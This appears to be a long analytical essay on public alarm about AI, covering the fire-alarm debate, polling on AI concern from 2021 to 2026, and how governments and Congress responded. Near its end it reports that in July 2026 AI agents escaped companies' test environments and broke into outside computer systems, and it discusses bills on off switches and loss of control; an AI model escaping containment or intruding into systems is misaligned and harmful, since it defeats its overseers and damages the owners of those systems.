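At least one of his predictions looks wrong, because ChatGPT impressed many people in conversation in 2022 without being AGI. Whether an alarm has since gone off depends on the definition. A later essay, *AI fire alarm scenarios*, proposes a testable one, roughly an event that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who writes about AI safety. By that standard, the public alarm of September 2026 would count only if it had also changed researchers' minds.

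### Grace's reply

Grace tentatively accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm rings as well, and the people sitting with actors still stay in their seats. In another film, volunteers who hear an alarm wait for instructions, and most leave readily once a person in a vest tells them to. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some people had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace cautions that the alarm in this last case may have come too late to matter. These are anecdotes and demonstrations, but a few of them are enough to show that alarms do not reliably get a group to act.

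Grace thinks alarms work mostly in more ordinary ways, such as waking people who are asleep and reaching people who haven't seen the smoke. In schools and dormitories, students also leave because someone in authority will be angry if they stay, and because the noise is unbearable. Alarms also let nervous people point to something other than their own fear. In AI, Grace says, it is easier to ask "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that you find AI frightening. All of these can help gradually, without a moment when everyone suddenly agrees.

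On this view, concern usually grows gradually. One person asks if anyone can smell something, another gets up to look, and the rest adjust their reactions. Grace gives the ozone layer and gene splicing as examples of dangers that people took seriously without an alarm. The history of the Berg letter supports this, though Berg and his colleagues controlled the technology and had time to act. Grace concedes that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

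Grace and Yudkowsky disagree most about what a doubter should do. Yudkowsky tells doubters to act now because no alarm is coming. Grace replies that the lack of an alarm is no reason to believe the danger is real. If most people thought the earth was flat, nobody should decide it was round just because no event would ever settle the question publicly. Grace instead advises doubters to look at the evidence and allow for the likelihood that everyone, themselves included, is acting calmer than they should. This seems the better rule, since Yudkowsky's argument about alarms would apply equally to an imaginary danger. He has separate arguments that the danger is real, and the case for acting depends on those.

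Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody chose how much smoke sets one off and taught everyone to leave when it rings. A government or company could do the same for AI by deciding in advance what response each test result would require. Someone who writes such a rule long before any emergency does not look frightened for doing so.

### From volunteers to governments

The students in the smoke experiment were strangers with a few minutes to decide and no duty to watch for smoke, whereas governments employ people to watch for dangers, and those people can hold meetings and commission calculations. The German and British officials who hurried to secure uranium in 1939 did so partly because they feared that other countries would move first. Watching others made these officials act sooner, the opposite of its effect on the students. Officials also have reasons for delay that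 the students lacked, since the students only had to walk into a corridor to report the smoke, while restraining a profitable industry costs money and loses votes.

The smoke experiment therefore cannot predict how a government will behave, but it does give a reason to look for a failure in which each official privately worries, sees that no colleague has said anything, and keeps quiet. Historians could test for this using diaries and minutes.

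Teichman and Zamir argue that exponential growth bias explains why governments were so slow to respond to COVID-19, and suggest it may also have delayed action on climate change. A minister looking at a few dozen cases could plausibly have misjudged what was coming, but could also have delayed because closing schools and shops is expensive and unpopular. The delay alone is not enough to tell which. The experiments by Lammers and colleagues support a more indirect effect. If voters who underestimate growth are less willing to accept restrictions, governments will find it harder to act early even when their own scientists have calculated the growth correctly.

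As a remedy, Teichman and Zamir want institutions to use set procedures and mathematical models instead of politicians' intuitions. This would help most where the growth rate is well measured. In AI, people often disagree about whether the growth will continue and whether it leads to danger, and they can't settle that with a model until they agree on what to put into it.

### February 2020 again

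In February 2026, Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company, tried to make readers less complacent about AI by comparing it to the pandemic. In *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), a shortened version of an essay that had gone viral on X, he asks them to remember February 2020. He recalls that people who stockpiled toilet paper seemed eccentric then, and that about three weeks later the entire world had changed. He thinks AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

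His main evidence is his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product that the AI has built and tested. He expects lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience soon, and repeats an estimate from people building AI that this will take one to five years.

Shumer attributes public disbelief to outdated experience with AI, rather than to either psychological mechanism. He says that many people tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024, rightly found it unreliable, and never looked again, while others use free versions that are more than a year behind. If task lengths double every four months, as in the example, someone who judges by a year-old system starts from an eighth of the true figure, even before making any mistake about growth. The forecasters who were given an outdated figure for AI revenue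 in 2025 had a milder form of the same problem.

This is plausible, but Shumer offers no experiment to support it. A good experiment would give a random half of a large group the newest systems for a month, then compare both halves' expectations and worries. The closest survey evidence is the shift in AI researchers' forecasts around the release of ChatGPT, but that is only a correlation, and it concerns expectations rather than worries. Using a capable system could convince people that AI is advancing quickly and also make it seem friendly, so they might worry less even as they expect advances sooner.

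John Coogan, who presents a technology talk show, agreed that people judge AI by outdated versions but disliked the analogy. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that infections follow an S-curve. They grow exponentially at first and then level off, because the virus runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model of this,

growth = r × y × (1 − y/K),

where y is the number infected, r the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. When y is 1% of K, growth is still 99% of what it would be with no ceiling. The S-curve was therefore little comfort in February 2020, and a ceiling on AI would be equally little comfort if it were far away. Nobody knows where it is.

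Coogan's objection about how AI spreads is better. People catch a virus without choosing to, while AI reaches most workplaces only after somebody buys it, learns to use it and trusts it with something important. Coogan expects bottlenecks everywhere, and time to adjust, because patients will still want a human surgeon and parents won't accept a robot teacher for their children. Anyone could catch COVID-19, but a person whose work had little to do with software had little reason to change their plans in February 2026.

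So far the economy has behaved more as Coogan expected, since by Todd's account most of it was still running as normal in October. That does not refute Shumer, who allowed up to five years and said the effects would take time to spread. Markets and institutions also slow only the effects that pass through them. A criminal with a capable hacking system can harm companies that have never bought any AI, so slow adoption is a much better reason for calm about jobs than about misuse.

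Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply to Shumer in *Fortune*, reject the comparison for a different reason. They see AI as a tool that anyone can direct, and say Shumer contradicts himself by claiming that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future while describing how he builds whole apps from a few sentences. But these can both be true, because a few companies determine the capabilities of a tool that millions of people use for their own purposes. Chilson and Frazier also object that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI. This may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is accurate.

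The analogy also has a selection bias, because Shumer chose COVID-19, an outbreak in which the worried minority turned out to be right. People who stayed calm about Ebola in 2014 looked sensible afterwards. The comparison can remind readers that a warning may sound ridiculous and still be correct. They would need evidence about AI itself and a stated probability to decide whether Shumer's warning is correct, and Shumer gives dates without probabilities.

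## What polls, searches and news coverage show about public attention

Shumer's essay went viral in February 2026, but journalists dated the general alarm about AI to September. On 12 September, Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries about cyberattacks and the end of civilization that had "reached a boil inside the office and around the dinner table". Two weeks later, Duncan Weldon wrote in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) that AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream". Polls show a slower change. Concern about AI in the United States jumped in 2023. Quinnipiac University got almost the same answers to a question about harm in March and September 2026.

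### What each measure captures

Many people who answer a poll question would never have raised it themselves. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, up to about a fifth of people choose it on some questions.

Poll results depend heavily on wording, especially in questions about extinction. In October 2025, about half of Americans said in a Yahoo/YouGov poll that AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. Around the start of June 2026, only 27% of registered voters said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In mid-September, Common Dreams ran an article titled *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University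 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Because the questions differ, these four figures shouldn't be read as a trend. For example, someone who gives extinction a 5% chance should call it unlikely, but may still be very concerned about it.

How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and uses only those that recruited people at random, leaving out polls of volunteers who sign up online. In one such volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did. The polling firm YouGov weights its answers to match the population, but they come from a volunteer panel, so its percentages deserve less trust than Pew's.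 A change between two YouGov surveys can still be informative if the panel's bias stays the same.

Search counts record what people do without a pollster's prompting. The usual source, Google Trends, publishes an index instead of the number of searches:

index = 100 × s / s_max,

where s is a term's share of all searches in a given week and s_max is its highest share in the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 searches in a million are about AI and extinction one week and 40 in a million the next. The index reads 5 and then 100, and it would read the same for a term a thousand times as popular. A new record also shrinks every earlier peak on the chart. The index gives no reasons either, so a frightened parent counts the same as a student with an essay to write. Searches for "ChatGPT" are especially poor evidence of concern, because many people type the name simply to reach the site.

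News counts measure what editors publish, not what people read. They also count copies. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), written for CNN, describes a mother who stopped suddenly on her way home from the school run when she saw insiders' warnings of extinction on her phone. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, put the same story on its website, so a simple count would include it at least twice. Stories are also hard to sort by subject. Weldon's column opens with extinction but is mostly about whether AI shares cost too much, so a search for the word "extinction" would wrongly count it as a story about that risk.

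Surveys of AI use depend on people noticing that they are using it. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of survey research, says that the public is now knowingly using AI-powered tools on a large scale for the first time. People had used AI in spam filters and film recommendations for years without thinking of it as AI. In June 2025, 32% of Americans told YouGov (2025) that they used AI tools at least weekly. The following spring, 37% said they did, and 26% said they never used them, according to YouGov (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a faster rise in one particular use, with 51% having used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier.

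### The polls since 2021

Few pollsters asked about AI regularly before ChatGPT, and Our World in Data (2026) names two YouGov surveys as among the few sources for long trends. The most useful American series is in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, for which Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The table starts with that series, followed by Gallup's question on whether AI does more harm than good, Quinnipiac's on harm in people's day-to-day lives, and YouGov's on whether people are concerned that AI will end the human race.

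| Share of Americans | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | | | | | 44% | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | | | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | |

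The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of the new level since. Concern that lasts this long is evidence for the general rule and against Yudkowsky's view that nothing would make it acceptable to worry. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone worried about fake videos or a lost job gives Pew the same answer as someone worried about AGI. More than a third of Americans were also more concerned than excited in 2021, before most of them had knowingly used an AI system.

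British polling goes back further. YouGov (2023) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% by about the start of June 2023, still far behind nuclear war at 55%. But people were no more likely than before to expect extinction in their lifetimes.

Concern did not rise steadily after 2023. Fear that AI would end the human race fell by ten points in the YouGov series, from 46% in YouGov (2023) to 36% in late 2024, a figure that comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Gallup's measure of harm fell too. Both later rose again. The rise in the YouGov series in spring 2025, from 37% to 43%, is only just large enough to take seriously. The June survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the March survey had the same, the margin on the difference is

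√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

Answers to other questions changed more. The share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, according to YouGov. On Quinnipiac's question, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same year, the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% (Quinnipiac University Poll 2026, trend tables). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, August 2026) described growing worry about jobs among young people.

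All of this happened before the September alarm. Four of Roser's five surveys had also finished by then, and all five found more Americans negative than positive about AI, so the public was already uneasy when the alarm began. The figure for Quinnipiac's question on harm then fell from 55% to 53%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Some attitudes toward AI did become more negative in 2026. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults later that month, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more of them were worried about the speed than in earlier surveys. The September warnings may have changed people's minds about the pace of AI without changing how they expected it to affect their own lives.

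### Concern without salience

An issue is salient when people think of it unprompted, or choose it over other issues when they must. Concern and salience can be very far apart. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% put it among their two most important issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. Of those who expected the end of humanity, then, about

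25 / 27 ≈ 93%

thought that at least two other things mattered more. Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem gives a similar picture, since only about 0.6% of Americans named technology at the end of 2025.

Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is a little unfair. The question gave no date, so some may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may have believed that no politician could do anything about it, or had more immediate concerns, such as paying rent. Another possible reason is that people expect AI to change other people's lives more than their own. In spring 2026, 61% of Americans told YouGov that AI would affect society a lot, while 19% said it would affect their own lives a lot.

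Questions about policy have the same weakness as questions about concern, because people can agree without giving anything up. In September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A poll that made people choose between AI rules and lower taxes or shorter hospital queues would be a better guide to how they might vote. A pollster would need to repeat Jain's question about the top two issues to find out whether AI became a top issue for people in September as well as a worry.

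### Use, capabilities or warnings

Three things could have set off the jumps in attention: people's own use of AI, new capabilities, and warnings from people inside the industry.

Personal use of ChatGPT is a poor explanation for the rise in concern about AI in 2023. Pew found that 38% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% around the start of August 2023. Only 14% had tried ChatGPT by March, so even if every one of them had gone from unworried to worried, that would only just account for the 14-point rise. More people had tried it by August, but most of the newly worried were probably reacting to something they had read or heard.

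Growing use of AI explains the following years no better. Use kept growing between 2023 and 2025, while Gallup's measure of perceived harm fell from 40% to 31%. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years before worsening again. Comparisons between users and non-users give mixed results. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. In 2025, weekly users were much more positive than other people about AI's effect on society, with 51% expecting it to be positive and 27% negative. Both findings could be true if people who use AI a lot take its power seriously and also like it. The kind of person who uses AI had also changed, since early users were presumably unusually interested in the subject.

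*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful of AI. This fits the idea that using AI makes people worry about it, but rich countries also differ from poor ones in their newspapers, their office jobs and how much people have to lose.

New capabilities do not explain the timing well, because the public hardly follows them. GPT-3 went largely unnoticed for two and a half years, and the mathematical breakthroughs of May and July 2026 did not start the alarm either. The same YouGov survey from that spring asked people to compare AI with professionals now and in ten years. On scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better, and 28% thought it would be better in a decade. For writing software the figures were 34% and 37%, and for translation they fell from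 47% to 45%. The public as a whole therefore expected almost no progress in ten years. People with such expectations cannot have become frightened by extrapolating a trend themselves, although someone else who had extrapolated it might frighten them.

The timing of public attention fits insiders' warnings best in 2026. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, and other current and former employees said publicly that it might wipe out the human race. The story was widely covered within days. Weldon attributes the attention to these statements, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also links its polling to that week's warnings.

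Insiders' warnings had less lasting effect in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers and company heads, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In early April, 46% of Americans were already concerned about AI ending the human race, and when YouGov (2023) asked again in November, 43% were. If the statement frightened people, the effect was gone by November. The April poll came shortly after two events in March, the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. A single poll taken after both events cannot show which of them affected public concern.

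Two polls can show that opinion changed between them, but anything that happened in the interval could be the cause. Dates are more useful for ruling causes out. The warnings of September 2026, for example, came too late to explain the rise in Quinnipiac's measure of harm between April 2025 and March 2026. A cause that affected everyone equally also does not easily explain the split between political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026. Both groups had lived through the same product releases and warnings, so politics must have affected how they reacted. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and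 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

The three explanations partly overlap. The employees who spoke out in September had seen what the newest systems could do, so new capabilities may have alarmed the public by first alarming these employees. Most people cannot judge a proof about fluid flow, but they can understand that someone has left a well-paid job out of fear, just as they could understand a photograph of Dolly the sheep.

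### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics thought the September coverage was harmful. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argued that the press's obsession with doomsday was hiding a deadlier problem, which was that American regulators no longer worked. He complained that the words "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in the coverage, and he would rather have read about companies using software to deny people health care or undermine unions. Natasha Lennard likewise objected in *The Intercept* that month that talk of extinction crowds out present harms.

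Bode also says there is no evidence that software is about to gain human awareness. That is a weaker argument, because a program can do great damage without being aware of anything. Bode accepts that criminals could use AI to make biological weapons or attack a power grid.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the crowding-out objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harms such as bias, or as beneficial, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People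 were more worried about those harms than about catastrophe in any case.

Because the experiments assigned headlines at random, they can show that a warning can cause concern, which the dates of polls cannot show. They also count against the simplest version of the objection, that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses this result to argue that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. This is plausible, since someone who distrusts AI companies has a reason to believe both kinds of warning.

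But Bode's complaint is mainly about newspapers, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. People can raise their ratings of every danger at once, but space on a front page and days in a legislative session are limited, so crowding out is more likely to show up in measures of salience than in measures of concern. Even there, a falling share would not prove it. If newspapers printed 100 stories about AI in August, 10 of them about extinction, and 300 in September, 120 of them about extinction, the share about other AI topics would fall from 90% to 60%, but the number would double from 90 to 180. Testing Bode's claim would require counting the stories about regulators and health insurance before and after the alarm, including those that don't mention AI.

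Polls taken after September give the objection little support. Park reports a sharp rise, driven by young adults, in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm the environment and schools over the next twenty years. Pew did this survey in mid-October, when warnings of extinction had been in the news for weeks. The warnings may have kept these worries from rising further, but they did not displace them. Most of the public also shares Bode's view that people are the bigger problem. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order.

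Some people who want more public pressure on AI companies think that talking about extinction does not work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Their conclusion that such warnings had not produced "sustained mobilization" was fair in November 2025. Ten months later, warnings of extinction got more attention in two weeks than most campaigns get in years, but by December 2026 the alarm was only three months old, too recent to call sustained.

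## How governments responded in 2023 and in 2026

Public attention to AI jumped in 2023 and again in September 2026, and both times politicians promised to act. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about when such attention leads to a law. Most of their examples are American cases about subjects such as pollution, transport and oil spills, but four of their theories also make predictions about AI.

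### Four theories of timing

The economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 article about public interest in the environment. In this cycle, only specialists worry about a problem at first. Then something dramatic alarms the public, which briefly becomes enthusiastic about solving it. People lose interest as they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, and another issue takes its place. Downs thought that agencies founded during the enthusiastic stage often outlive it. On this theory, a government acts soon after the alarm or probably not at all, though Downs didn't say how long each stage lasts.

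John Kingdon based his theory of policy windows, published in 1984, on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He distinguished three streams: the problems officials are worried about, the proposals specialists have ready, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and who holds office. A previously blocked law can pass when somebody brings all three together during a policy window, which usually closes quickly. A disaster or an election can open a window. Attention is therefore not enough if no proposal is ready or the people in power object.

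Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology in 1993. They argued that policy on most subjects hardly changes for years, because a small circle of officials, companies and experts controls it and outsiders accept their description of the subject. For instance, outsiders long accepted that nuclear power meant progress and cheap electricity. If critics persuade people to see the subject differently, and take the dispute to a new committee, court or state legislature, policy can change a lot quickly. The theory predicts few changes of moderate size.

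Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents for a 1997 book on focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Birkland expected that attention would rise immediately after such an event and that groups already seeking a change would use it as an argument. For example, Congress had argued about oil-spill liability since the 1970s, and it passed a law 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989.

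### Open letters and an executive order

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who had founded his own AI company that month. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one, but no government did.

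On 16 May Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Altman suggested that the government license the most powerful models. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In June Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. In July seven companies made a voluntary promise to President Joe Biden to test their models before release.

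Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 334 days after the release of ChatGPT. It required companies to tell the government when they used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and to share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. This let him act without Congress, as Clinton had done on cloning, but the next president could undo the order just as easily. According to NOTUS, technology groups threatened to challenge it.

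The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that AI might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models.

Congress held hearings but passed no law binding the makers of large models. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index, and its next edition reported a further rise of 21.3% in 2024. These counts include speeches in favour of AI as well as warnings.

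### Which rule came first

The policy lag after ChatGPT depends on which rule counts as the first binding one.

| Rule | Date it took effect | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on "deep synthesis" | 10 January 2023 | 41 days |
| Italian order against ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 4 months |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months |
| Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 months |
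| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| EU power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |

Chinese officials issued rules on deep synthesis, which covers programs that generate text, pictures or voices, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The officials wanted to stop fake videos and keep control of political information, and cannot have been responding to ChatGPT. Italy's data-protection authority used a European privacy law from 2018 to stop OpenAI from handling Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

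These early rules did not address the dangers that alarmed the signatories of the extinction statement. The first rule on catastrophic risk was Biden's order, so by that measure the lag was 11 months. As with earlier technologies, governments acted fastest when they already had the legal power they needed.

### The law that Europe had already started

The European Commission, the EU's executive, convened a group of experts in 2018, published a discussion paper in 2020, and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. No public alarm about AI preceded these steps, which shows that governments can attend to a technology's risks before the public does.

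However, the Commission had proposed to regulate uses of AI, not models. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and to set requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. A language model that could do thousands of things fell into no category until somebody used it for a specific purpose.

The member states' governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT was released. Slovenia, which was chairing their talks, suggested an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021. The position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022 covered such systems but left the details for later. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too late to have had much influence on a text that officials had spent months negotiating.

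ChatGPT made general-purpose models the main dispute in the later negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on their makers. In November the French, German and Italian governments objected that binding rules would hurt European companies, and proposed a code of conduct instead. Negotiators agreed on 8 December that all makers of general-purpose models would have to document them. Makers of the most powerful models, in practice those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would also have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

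The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month. The largest fine is

max(3% × worldwide annual turnover, €15 million),

so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably have contained much weaker rules for these models. Without the proposal of 2021, legislators alarmed in 2023 would have had no bill to add them to, and a new European law usually takes several years.

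### American policy between the two alarms

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. At the next big summit, in Paris that February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. Both countries soon removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes.

The main American argument about AI law then became whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI. In the summer of 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to override state AI laws, but other Republicans helped defeat the attempt. Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* recounts that Trump responded in December with an order telling federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit some of those states' funding.

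In the spring of 2026 the administration began to worry about the models themselves. NOTUS attributes this to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding weaknesses in software that it alarmed intelligence officials. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. The order allowed 30 days for the review, though an earlier version would have allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Cooperation is voluntary, whereas Biden's order required companies to report, so PPC Land (2026) exaggerates when it calls the change "a full circle, completed in 17 months".

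The leading companies agreed to a framework for these reviews on 4 August at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders could not learn which models it covered.

The American government reacted to a dangerous capability months before the public became alarmed in September. As with uranium in 1939, officials acted early when specialists warned them of a threat to national security. They also kept much of their response secret, so their concern did little to alarm the public.

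### A resignation on 8 September

In July 2026, AI agents escaped companies' test environments and broke into outside computer systems. Several safety researchers had also left their companies because they worried about the technology's risks.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months and gave up his shares. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team studying how to keep AI under control, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believed extinction could come in the next few years.

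By 10 September Coxon's post had 142 million views. Far fewer people had read it, since every appearance on a screen counts as a view, but the readers certainly included members of Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for action by the end of the week. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee and a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

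Not everyone in Congress believed Coxon. The most senior Democrat on one House committee, who asked not to be named, told Solender, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly so that other members' staff would not have to spend time learning about the subject.

### Why earlier warnings had less effect

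Coxon was not well known, and more famous people had already said what he said. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement the same month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been giving similar warnings for years. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the true but vague explanation that the "tone and timing struck a nerve".

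One difference is that Coxon gave up a job and shares to issue the warning. When the head of an AI company warns about AI and then raises billions to build more of it, listeners can reasonably suspect hypocrisy or marketing. It is harder to suspect Coxon of either, although people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Hubinger and Marks also risked annoying their employer, and because they agreed with Coxon, it was difficult to treat Coxon as one unhappy employee.

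Personal sacrifice cannot be the whole explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Newspapers covered his warnings, but no comparable rush of bills followed in Congress.

The July breaches are probably the more important difference. In 2024, a warning about AI escaping control described something that had not happened outside experiments. By September 2026, agents had escaped and hacked real systems, and VandeHei and Allen describe Washington as "already rattled" by this. They also note that laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them. Outsiders can therefore learn something from an insider's fear that they could not find out themselves, but they cannot check it.

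Politicians had other reasons to listen. The midterm elections were eight weeks away when Coxon resigned, and many voters already disliked AI companies because of data centres, electricity bills and lost jobs. It is impossible to tell from one case how much the breaches, the resignation, the election and voters' dislike of AI companies each mattered.

### The bills

Members of Congress had several proposals to choose from, and some were older than the alarm.

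| Sponsors | What the bill would do | What had happened by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | sponsors asked for a vote |
| Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | make large developers publish safety plans; block state laws on AI development for three years | too little support |
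| Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | require an off switch; let Homeland Security order shutdowns | too little support |
| Kennedy (Republican) | require an off switch that companies control | one senator blocked it |
| Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | no vote |
| Warner and Schatz (Democrats) | create a safety board with enforceable standards | one senator blocked it |

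Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who had questioned Altman in 2023, introduced their bill in September 2025. A year later they wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they argued that agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. The senators based their case more on the breaches than on predictions of extinction.

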